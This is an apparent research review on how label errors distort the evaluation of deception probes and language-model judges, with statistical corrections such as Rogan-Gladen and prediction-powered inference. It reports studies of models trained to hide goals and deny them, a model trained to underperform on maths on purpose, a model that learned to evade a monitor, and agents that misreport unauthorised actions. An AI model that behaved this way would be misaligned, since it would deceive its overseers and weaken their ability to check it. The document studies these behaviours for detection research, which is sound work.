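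Length accounts for part of this. ROUGE-L consistently scored answers of more than 100 tokens below 0.3, whether or not they were right, and Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.89 on Mistral. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. But perplexity correlated with length at −0.42 on Mistral, so longer answers tended to have lower perplexity. Labels that penalise long answers should therefore lower the AUROC of a detector that treats high perplexity as a sign of error, and length may not explain why perplexity's AUROC was high.

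Length can also be a real clue to whether an answer is correct. When Janiak and colleagues showed Mistral five example answers first and used GPT-4o-mini's labels, the average length of sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. Santilli and colleagues found length much less useful when a language model graded the answers. They had asked for a single brief sentence, so the answers may have varied less in length. Reporting length as a baseline at least shows how much a detector adds to it.

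Replacing ROUGE with another similarity measure wouldn't solve the problem, since ROUGE matched GPT-4o-mini's labels better than BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval, with AUROCs of 0.878 on Llama and 0.825 on Mistral. Much of the problem may come from the fixed threshold, because Santilli and colleagues found that the best threshold varied with the task and how wordy the answers were.

Both teams recommend language models as graders because they agree better with people. Janiak and colleagues had three people check each of 200 answers. These reviewers agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both figures are probably worse than on ordinary data. Still, GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly right answers that it marked wrong, and a detector that reacts to the same features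 would score better than it should. Santilli and colleagues warn that this is more likely when the same language model both grades the answers and forms part of the detector.

### Why deception is hard to label

An answer to a trivia question can be checked against a reference, but whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an outcome. They describe three problems with existing test examples.

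Behaviour that looks strategic can be closer to a reflex. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or training may have given it a habit of criticising some applicants. To tell which, researchers would need to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model were planning.

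Another problem is role-play. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but included stage directions about its posture and expression, as if writing fiction. Newer and larger models mostly rated MASK prompts as unlikely to occur in real use, and when asked who would write them, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may itself have caused the suspicion.

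Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. But after a MASK prompt, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. A researcher who labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may therefore be mislabelling an honest mistake.

A probe could learn label errors that follow a pattern. If most of the "deceptive" examples are role-play and the honest ones aren't, a probe that detects fiction will score very well. The benchmark can't reveal this because its labels also treat role-play as deception.

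Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds and found each one useful but incomplete:

- Researchers can look for statements the model believes to be false, without asking about intent. Such statements are easier to elicit, but someone still has to establish the belief, and it is unclear whether a character's line in a story counts.
- They can take labels from the model's written reasoning. A stated plan to deceive is good evidence, but this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so it can't show whether a probe detects deception or only deception that the model has put into words.
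- They can train a known belief into a model. They then have to check that the model really holds it, which is as hard as checking any other belief, and harder still if the model has also learned to hide it.
- They can study agents in realistic tasks, where actions may contradict words. Such cases have more possible explanations, and the models available in late 2025 may not have deceived strategically in them at all.
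- They can hope that probes trained on simple lies also detect strategic ones. This may work, but testing it requires the labelled examples that are missing.

Research on human lies has similar difficulties. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on detecting lies from text and found that only 12.46% used statements whose truth could be verified. In a more common design, researchers instruct some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, without checking what they say. Classifiers were 5.7 percentage points more accurate on such data than on verifiable data, perhaps because the instructions separate the two groups too cleanly. Where researchers inferred deception from evidence such as court decisions, accuracy was 5.2 points lower.

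These differences are between studies that also varied in other ways. The same statistical model predicts an accuracy of 12.8% for the least reliable labels, far worse than guessing. Loconte and colleagues caution that the model can't fully separate the effects of labels and data source. But the results fit the inflation rule, since poor labels can raise a score as well as lower it.

### Labels based on what a model believes

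Hollinsworth and colleagues look for known falsehoods. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model says so when it has no incentive to say otherwise, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

For the second kind, they asked models multiple-choice questions and kept only those that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer, and collected replies that followed the hint and replies that didn't. This gave 197 to 601 questions per model.

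A model that follows a hint might have come to believe the hinted answer, which is the belief problem again. The test partly avoids this by asking a follow-up question, such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" If the model followed the hint, "yes" is false even if the model now believes the hinted answer. The probe compares the model's activations on "yes" and "no".

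The best probes came close to perfect AUROCs on most of the larger models, but so did a much simpler method that compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. The models evidently concealed little, and Smith and colleagues regard a model's readiness to admit a lie as a sign that the lie isn't very strategic.

A harder test used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A model with the goal and a model without it could give the same denial word for word, so the text alone was not enough to determine the label. The test included only lies that a monitor had also detected in the model's written reasoning. The probes didn't see that reasoning, but their scores still don't show how well they would detect lies that a model never spells out there.

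One of the eight models, trained to do badly at maths on purpose, has a label that is open to dispute. The probe barely distinguished this model's denials from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal, which would make its denials honest and the label wrong. Their evidence comes from activation oracles and from a further test, in which including an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation raised the AUROC to 0.93. The explanation is plausible, but researchers who question labels mainly where they differ from the probe's output will tend to correct the errors that lower its score and leave those that raise it.

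### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Even when every label is correct, it can be unclear what a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained on these conversations to read the truth gets the same labels as one trained to read the expected answer, so the two probes are identical. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer add up to 1.

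Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model lied to rivals every time. On the rival conversations, a truth probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the expected answer. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation identified the truth perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score didn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

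Testing on more ally conversations wouldn't have exposed the problem. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu trained one probe on the ally conversations for one prompt and took another from a different prompt. Both were 100% accurate on new ally conversations with the first prompt, but their AUROCs for truth with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986. A truth probe trained on allies can also work with rivals. The AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.969 for two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was.

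The probes trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples, so the different labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt stated the secret outright, and the probe may have decoded a copy that the model retained. When a model had to work out the value from a comparison, such a probe could still decode it from later layers, but none of the models in that version lied reliably.

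The remedy is to train on examples where the possible labels disagree. Much of Hollinsworth and colleagues' training data has this property. They took honest and deceptive replies and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "yes" or "no". "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive reply and the truth after an honest one. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the first reply nor the word "yes" predicts the label on its own. For strategic deception, though, the remedy needs trustworthy examples of a model deceiving, which Smith and colleagues describe as scarce.

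### When patterned errors cost more than random ones

Patterned errors in the training labels can also do more damage to a classifier than the same number of random ones. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured this on Laya, a model of about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. They corrupted some of its 2,818 training labels and tested it on 1,065 items with unaltered labels. Random errors replaced the label with any wrong option, while patterned errors always replaced it with the option that versions of Laya trained on the original labels were most likely to confuse it with.

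| Training labels replaced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, at random | −3.4 points |
| 40%, at random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, with the most confusable option | −7.4 points |

Random errors among twelve options mostly cancel out. If 20% of the labels for one option are wrong, each of the other eleven gets less than 2% of that option's labels, so the right option still stands out. If all the errors go to one similar option, the labels give the model consistent evidence for the wrong answer.

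Each figure comes from a single training run. Accuracy without added errors varied by 0.1 points over four runs, so the gap between 3.4 and 7.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance, although runs with added errors may vary more. Khan and Misri used the test items to identify the confusable options, which may have made those errors slightly more harmful. They didn't test assigning all the wrong labels to an arbitrary option, so the experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from concentrating the errors on one option or from that option's similarity to the right answer. For a probe with two classes, each item has only one possible wrong label, so the comparable danger is errors that concentrate on one kind of item.

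The errors in real labels may well resemble the harmful kind more closely. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on questions with unordered options, it chose the confusable option. Laya matched the original label on about 60% of the disputed items. If the second model was right about every disputed item, Laya's accuracy on them was at most 40%, and its overall score was at least 0.7 points too high. The second model was probably wrong about some, so these figures only illustrate the inflation rule.

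### When label errors hide or create an effect

Patterned errors can also hide a real signal. Suppose a probe matches 70% of the labels in a test set, and 20% of the labels are wrong. The random-error formula gives a true accuracy of 83%, but if the probe is right about every mislabelled item, its true accuracy is 90%. Anyone who treated 70% as the true accuracy would greatly underestimate how predictable the outcome is.

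If the probe instead repeats every wrong label, the same 70% means a true accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing when the classes are balanced. To correct a score, the researcher therefore needs to know both how many labels are wrong and how often the probe repeats the wrong ones.

Label errors that follow a pattern can also distort comparisons between two conditions. Suppose an AI agent lies in 30% of its reports, and a researcher tries to reduce this by altering its activations. The agent still lies just as often, but its lies are more subtle, so the automatic judge misses 40% of them instead of 10%. The measured rate of lying falls from 27% to 18%, and the intervention appears to work. This can happen even if the judge is accurate on average.

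*The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of agents that take unauthorised actions and then report on their work, includes a check for patterned label errors. The researchers drew 235 reports from five groups, including reports with and without the intervention, and had a new annotator label them again. The annotator saw the task, the log of actions and the report, but not the model, the condition or the original label. The sample included at most 15 reports from each group that the judge had marked as misrepresenting what happened. Even if the annotator confirmed all 15, up to 18% of such labels in that group could still be wrong at 95% confidence, so a check of this size would detect only large differences in label error between conditions.

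## How can estimates be corrected when the errors are systematic?

In the example of 10,000 replies, the probe flags 8% although only 4% contain a lie. A researcher who knows how often the probe flags honest replies and how often it misses lies can estimate the true share from the flagged share. A small audit sample with trusted labels can provide both error rates.

Most recent experiments on such corrections test language-model judges rather than probes. The formulas need only a yes-or-no verdict on each item, so they also apply to a probe with a threshold. Some formulas assume that error rates stay the same across datasets, which is harder to defend for a probe because its input changes whenever a developer updates the underlying model.

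### Working back from the flagged share

If a share π of the replies are lies, the probe rightly flags π × TPR of all replies and wrongly flags (1 − π) × FPR, so

flagged share = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives the estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

base rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04, the true base rate. The same algebra applies to random label noise with known rates, except that here the probe's verdicts take the place of the labels.

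The estimate depends heavily on the FPR when the behaviour is rare. If the FPR is 7%, the same flagged share implies a base rate of (0.08 − 0.07) / (0.80 − 0.07), or about 1.4%. At 9% the estimate is negative. An audit of 100 honest replies can't distinguish an FPR of 5% from one of 7%, since five false alarms and seven are both ordinary results for either. The TPR matters much less here. If it were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would only rise to 4.6%.

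The denominator is Youden's J, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by 1/J. A one-point error in the flagged share becomes a 1.3-point error in the corrected estimate when J is 0.75, and a ten-point error when J is 0.1.

The error rates and the flagged share must also be measured on the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges that check transaction agents, found that the judge's TPR was about 0.2. With that TPR and no false alarms, a flagged share of 2% would mean a true rate of 10%. But the TPR was measured over failure patterns and the flagged share over single conversation turns, so the study presents its correction only as an illustration. It also warns that when a judge misses this much, a flagged share near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

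### Comparing the audit sample with the full data

Another approach doesn't estimate TPR or FPR at all. Suppose a researcher draws 500 more replies at random from the same traffic and obtains trusted labels for them. The labels show 25 lies (5%), and the probe flags 45 of the replies (9%). On the full data the probe flags only 8%, which suggests that the audit sample happened to contain slightly more lies than usual. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the trusted rate by this difference:

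estimate = trusted rate in the audit sample + (flagged share in the full data − flagged share in the audit sample)

This gives 5% + (8% − 9%) = 4%, which is the same as 8% − (9% − 5%). The probe overstates the rate by four percentage points in the audit sample, so the researcher subtracts four points from the flagged share. The correction works as long as the audit sample is drawn at random from the replies of interest, regardless of why the probe overstates the rate or which replies it gets wrong.

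The probe must also be independent of the audit sample. If the probe had been trained on those 500 replies, it would make fewer errors on them than on new ones, and the correction would be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that no statistical test can verify this independence, so researchers have to document where the training data came from.

Plain PPI gives the difference in flagged shares full weight, even if the probe is barely related to the truth and the difference is mostly noise. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the difference by a weight λ:

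estimate = 5% + λ × (8% − 9%)

With λ = 0, the researcher ignores the probe and reports the trusted rate, and with λ = 1 the formula is plain PPI. The best weight depends on how much a flag reveals. Suppose that 21 of the 45 flagged replies in the audit sample are lies, along with 4 of the 455 unflagged ones. A flagged reply is then 46 percentage points more likely to be a lie than an unflagged one, so a one-point difference in flagged share should move the estimate by about 0.46 points. The exact weight is slightly smaller because the full data are finite. With n replies in the full data and m in the audit sample, it is

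λ = n / (n + m) × (share of lies among flagged − share of lies among unflagged)

which is 0.44 here and gives an estimate of 4.6%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general theory that leads to the same figure. The theory is based on the efficient influence function, which statisticians use to find the smallest variance an estimator can achieve in large samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, the method counts each flagged reply as 21/45 of a lie and each unflagged reply as 4/455 of a lie. The average over all 10,500 replies is 4.6%. Fitting the base rate, TPR and FPR together by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed counts most probable, also gives 4.6%.

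Chen and colleagues prove that these three methods are equally precise in large samples, that plain PPI is less precise and that Rogan-Gladen is the least precise. The table applies their variance formulas to the example, using the probe's true error rates. The last column shows how many randomly chosen replies would need trusted labels to reduce the margin to one percentage point.

| Method | Estimate from this audit sample | 95% margin with 500 trusted labels | Trusted labels for a margin of ±1 point |
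|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 5.0% | ±1.7 points | 1,500 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.7% | ±2.8 points | 7,100 |
| PPI | 4.0% | ±2.1 points | 2,900 |
| PPI++ or efficient influence function | 4.6% | ±1.5 points | 1,100 |

Plain PPI matches the true value here by luck. On average, both it and Rogan-Gladen do worse than using the trusted labels alone. With plenty of unlabelled data, plain PPI improves on the trusted labels only if flagged replies are at least 50 percentage points more likely to be lies than unflagged ones. Probes for rare behaviour usually have low precision, so many will fail this condition. PPI++ improves on the trusted labels, but the 10,000 probe verdicts help only as much as about 190 extra trusted labels would.

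A threshold also discards information in the scores. The efficient method can use the scores directly by fitting a curve that maps each score to the share of lies at that score, much as in rescaling. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the judge gave one of three ratings and the true quality was a continuous number. When quality didn't rise evenly with the rating, learning a separate average quality for each rating gave narrower intervals than PPI++, and both methods had correct coverage.

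A single weight can also discard the predictions of an informative probe. Suppose a probe flags lies more often than honest replies in one half of the traffic and less often in the other half. If the two effects cancel, the best overall weight is zero and PPI++ uses only the trusted labels, even though the probe is informative in each half. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct a similar case and show that using predictions only in the region where they are informative reduces the variance without adding bias. They developed the method partly because the gains from PPI++ are often small in practice.

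### Correcting a probe's accuracy

PPI works for any average over items, including a probe's accuracy. Suppose cheap labels from an automatic grader put the accuracy at 90% on the full test set. On the audit sample, the probe's accuracy is 91% with the cheap labels and 86% with trusted ones. The corrected accuracy is

86% + (90% − 91%) = 85%

The cheap labels overstate the probe's accuracy by five points because the probe repeats some of the grader's errors. PPI corrects this without separate estimates of how many labels are wrong and how often the probe repeats those errors, because the audit sample measures their combined effect. If 9% of the cheap labels are wrong, a five-point overstatement means the probe repeats seven in nine of those errors.

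With 10,000 error-prone labels, 500 trusted ones and this error pattern, the corrected accuracy has a margin of ±2.7 points, compared with ±3.0 for the trusted labels alone. The correction therefore helps mainly by removing the five-point bias, but using the trusted labels alone would also avoid that bias, with almost as small a margin.

The same calculation works for precision, which is an average over flagged items. AUROC is an average over pairs, and each item appears in many pairs, so its interval needs a different formula.

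### How the intervals include uncertainty about the error rates

An interval based only on the 10,000 flags would be 8% ± 0.5 points, which is far from the true 4%. Replacing 8% with the corrected estimate but keeping the 0.5-point margin would also be wrong, because it would treat the TPR and FPR as known.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build an interval for the Rogan-Gladen estimate that covers both sources of uncertainty. Write F for the flagged share among n replies, π for the corrected estimate, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of honest replies and lies in the audit sample. The variance is approximately

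[F(1 − F) / n + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / m₀ + π² × TPR(1 − TPR) / m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

With an audit sample of 480 honest replies and 20 lies, uncertainty about the FPR accounts for 82% of the variance in the corrected estimate, uncertainty about the TPR for 11%, and sampling error in the 10,000 unlabelled replies for 7%. Running the probe on a million unlabelled replies instead of 10,000 would therefore barely reduce the uncertainty.

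A small audit sample can make the formula understate uncertainty. If the probe catches all 20 lies in the sample, the estimated TPR is 100% and its term in the formula becomes zero, even though 20 lies are too few to show that the probe never misses. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one success and one failure to the counts, which changes 20/20 to 21/22, or 95%.

In simulations, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. There were 10,000 runs for each of 21 true accuracies, and each run had 1,000 test items and 200 audited ones. The uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except near 75%, where the two kinds of error cancel out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at all 21 accuracies. On human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, the corrected intervals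 contained the true win rates of six models in 95–99% of random splits.

The uncertainty is larger for comparisons, which depend on two corrected estimates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the measured rates in two experimental conditions separately, which reduced the difference between them from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. Once the interval included uncertainty about the scorer's error rates, it ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so the two conditions might not differ at all. The interval doesn't account for errors in the reference labels, which came from another language model.

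A researcher can use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval without deriving a formula. This means redrawing the audit sample and the unlabelled data at random, with replacement, thousands of times and repeating the whole correction each time. The spread of the results gives the interval. If several items come from the same conversation or task, the researcher has to redraw whole conversations or tasks rather than individual items.

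### When the judge or probe is too weak to help

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for when a Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than the trusted labels alone. At a base rate of 50%, it implies that a judge with the same accuracy on both classes must be right more than 85% of the time, even with a large audit sample and unlimited judge verdicts. At a base rate of 4%, the required accuracy is about 97%.

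None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model answers. Chatbot Arena is a hard case because people often disagree about which of two good answers is better. A probe for something more clear-cut could perform far better than these judges, but few of the probes described so far would reach 97% on both classes.

Chen and colleagues found that Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of the efficient method in simulations with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. They also used Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as the audit sample. The judges' estimated J ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46.

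Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% Rogan-Gladen intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average, so they ruled out few possible values. Intervals from plain PPI averaged 35 to 44 points, and those from PPI++, the efficient method and maximum likelihood averaged 27 to 30. The intervals from these last three methods contained the true win rate about as often as they should. For some judges and model pairs, the uncorrected intervals never contained it.

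Chen and colleagues don't compare these widths with those the trusted labels would give alone. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each audit sample would give a 90% interval roughly 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges probably added nothing to the precision of these estimates. The theory predicts this for such a low J, because the best PPI++ weight is then close to zero. A weight that small limits the damage a weak judge can do, but also limits how much the judge can improve the estimate.

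### When the audit sample comes from somewhere else

The reason to use Rogan-Gladen is that it still works when the audit sample and real traffic have different base rates, as long as the probe's TPR and FPR are the same in both. Suppose the audit sample is half lies and half honest replies, and the probe flags 42.5% of it but only 8% of the traffic. PPI gives 50% + (8% − 42.5%) = 15.5%, and PPI++ gives about 25%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 4%, because it uses the audit sample only to estimate the TPR and FPR.

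Lee and colleagues demonstrated this by keeping the true accuracy of the test data at 50% while varying that of the audit sample from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, so they prefer it despite its wider intervals. Chen and colleagues prefer the efficient methods, but they assume that the audit sample is a random part of the data and leave changes in the base rate to future work. The two recommendations are compatible because they suit different audit samples. If a researcher can draw a random audit sample from the target traffic, PPI++ or the efficient method is the better choice, since Rogan-Gladen's tolerance of a different base rate brings no benefit there. Rogan-Gladen is for cases where the only trusted labels come from an older or artificial dataset.

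Even then, its assumption can fail without any sign in the data. Base rates often rise because a new kind of behaviour appears. Suppose the share of lies rises from 4% to 8%, and the probe catches only 30% of the new lies. It then flags 9% of the traffic, and the formula with the old TPR gives (0.09 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 5.3%. The estimate rises by only a third of the true increase. For language-model judges, Lee and colleagues argue that error rates are plausibly stable when the judge and prompt stay the same, though they note that length and style can influence a judge. This argument is weaker for a probe if the developer fine-tunes the model it reads.

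Reweighting can adapt PPI to an audit sample whose mix of conversations differs from the traffic's. If half the audited conversations are about code but only a fifth of the traffic is, each audited conversation about code should count for 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and each of the others for 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. This works if the audited conversations on each subject are a fair sample of the traffic on that subject. Reweighting can't directly correct for an audit sample chosen to be half lies, because the right weights depend on the base rate of lies, which is what the researcher is trying to estimate.

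If a probe outputs calibrated probabilities, researchers can also use them to estimate a changed base rate. They guess the new rate, adjust the odds of every score to match it, and average the adjusted probabilities to get a better guess. They repeat these steps until the guess stops changing. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) tested this on a classifier trained on simulated data with a base rate of 1% and applied where the rate was 5%. The probabilities averaged 2.9% before adjustment and 5.0% after. The method needs no trusted labels from the new data, but it assumes that lies and honest replies each keep the same distribution of scores, which is a stronger condition than a stable TPR and FPR at one threshold.

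### Reusing error rates across models

Measuring a judge's TPR and FPR once and using them for every model it grades can fail badly, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Given Rogan-Gladen's tolerance, a researcher might reuse the rates this way to save labels.

A small difference in a monitor's error rates between two models can create a large error in the estimated difference between them. Suppose models A and B both lie in 4% of replies, and a monitor has a TPR of 80% on both, but its FPR is 5% on A and 7% on B. The monitor flags 9.9% of B's replies. If this figure is corrected using A's error rates, the estimated base rate for B is 6.6%. If the TPR were only 35% on both models, with the same FPRs, the estimate for B would be 10.4%.

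Fiedler compared the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. The version of Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates used twice as many trusted labels as the other corrections.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
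| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate audit samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the correction with shared error rates was further from the truth than no correction, and its interval was entirely on the wrong side of zero. When two models share error rates, the FPR cancels out of the comparison and the correction only divides the uncorrected difference by J, which can enlarge the difference but never reverse its sign. Mistral's J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers, and dividing the uncorrected difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. On Gemma's answers, Mistral's J was 0.09, so it barely distinguished right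 answers from wrong ones.

In biology, PPI++ estimated the direction of the difference correctly but overestimated its size. Three of its four intervals, across two judges and two audit sample sizes, did not contain the true value. The intervals were computed largely from the same trusted labels, so one unrepresentative audit sample could explain all three misses.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between the models, before trusting any correction with shared rates. An interval for the difference that excludes zero, as in biology, is a clear warning, but one that includes zero is little evidence that shared rates are safe. In maths the interval included zero, and the correction with shared rates still gave a false difference of nine points. Checking J for each model also requires trusted labels for each model, which uses up much of the saving. Fiedler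 also advises stating which estimator was used, what the interval covers and whether the models shared an audit sample. When J is low, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of searching for the estimator with the most favourable result.

Sharing error rates across models is probably even riskier for probes, because activations differ between models. The same applies to comparing one model before and after training, a common way to test whether an intervention makes a model more honest.

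### Keeping the error rates within a plausible range

When trusted labels are scarce, a joint fit of the base rate, TPR and FPR can settle on implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by restricting TPR and FPR to set ranges. By default, these ranges are 75% credible intervals computed from the audit sample. Given the audit counts and a neutral starting assumption, each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true value.

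In the 500-reply audit sample, the probe caught 21 of 25 lies and flagged 24 of 475 honest replies. The allowed ranges would be about 0.73 to 0.90 for the TPR and 0.04 to 0.06 for the FPR. The unconstrained fit gives a TPR of 0.82 and an FPR of 0.045, both within these ranges, so the limits have no effect here. The limits change the estimates only when the flagged share in the full data would put the unconstrained fit outside these ranges, which is more likely with few trusted labels.

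The method accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case, where the researcher fixes TPR and FPR at single values. If those values are slightly wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data is collected, while the variance of an unconstrained fit shrinks towards zero. Fixing the values can therefore improve the estimate when the audit sample is small but worsen it when the sample is large. The assumed FPR needs the most care when the behaviour is rare. At a base rate of 4%, an error in the FPR shifts the estimate 24 times as much as an equal error in the TPR.

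They measured the gain in mean squared error on two tasks. One was to estimate how often a small Qwen model misclassified toxic comments, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The other was to estimate the share of unsafe replies from Alpaca-7B, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. On both tasks, the constrained fit's error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and the efficient method, roughly the reduction that 10% more trusted labels would give.

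A second version groups the items by the judge's confidence and fits separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on the first task and more than 30% on the second when labels were scarce, but the gains shrink as trusted labels accumulate. A probe's score could also define such groups. The mathematical results cover only fixed values, not ranges taken from the same audit sample as the fit.

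### Choosing which items to audit

A random audit sample of 500 replies contains about 40 that the probe flags. Of the flagged replies, 40% are lies, compared with fewer than 1% of the unflagged ones, so it is less certain whether a flagged reply is a lie. The researcher can therefore make the estimate more precise by auditing more flagged replies. The best split for this probe is about 157 flagged and 343 unflagged, which reduces the margin of error from ±1.5 to ±1.1 points with the same number of labels.

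About 13% of the replies in such a sample would be lies, so the researcher has to weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their shares of traffic. If lies make up 40% of flagged replies, which are 8% of traffic, and 0.87% of the other 92%, the estimated rate is 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.0087 = 4%. A team that audits only flagged replies can estimate the probe's precision but cannot estimate, even with weighting, how many lies the probe misses.

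*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) generalises this design. Each item has its own probability of being audited, which is higher where the model is likely to be wrong, and each audited item is weighted by the inverse of that probability. An item with a 10% chance of being audited counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be audited. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) adapts the idea to cases where predictions exist for a whole population, and gives diagnostics for when those predictions help.

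For Rogan-Gladen, the choice is how many lies and how many honest replies to audit. A half-and-half sample of 500 would widen the margin in the example from ±2.8 to ±3.5 points, because it leaves only 250 honest replies for estimating the FPR. Lee and colleagues suggest first auditing about ten items of each class and then setting the ratio as

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1 / flagged share − 1) × √(FPR / (1 − TPR))

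Here the rule gives about six honest replies per lie and a margin of ±2.8 points, which is no better than the margin from random sampling. The rule assumes a TPR near 1 and an FPR near 0, so it is less exact for this probe.

Finding the lies is harder. A random audit of 50 replies contains two lies on average and has a 13% chance of containing none, in which case it can't provide a TPR. A researcher can instead instruct the model to lie, but the TPR on instructed lies may differ from the TPR on lies in real traffic, and Rogan-Gladen requires the two to be equal.

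### Several imperfect labellers and no trusted labels

When researchers have several imperfect labellers but no trusted labels, they can use latent-class methods, which go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. These methods treat the true class as a hidden variable and infer each labeller's error rates from the pattern of agreement. They assume that labellers err independently given the true class. With three labellers and two classes, there are seven unknowns (the base rate and a TPR and FPR for each labeller). The frequencies of the eight possible combinations of verdicts must add up to 1, so seven of them are independent, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns.

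A simpler case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three labellers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on lies and honest replies alike. If they err independently, the first two agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Define a pair's excess agreement as twice its agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first labeller,

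accuracy = ½ + ½ × √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 90%

The same formula recovers 80% and 70% for the others, without a single trusted label.

Suppose the second and third labellers share many errors, so that they agree on 80% of items instead of 62%. Their accuracies and their agreement with the first labeller are unchanged. The formula now estimates the three labellers' accuracies as 75%, 97% and 82%. The best labeller appears to be the worst, because the formula treats agreement between the other two as evidence that they are right. Using more items would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

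Language models do share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

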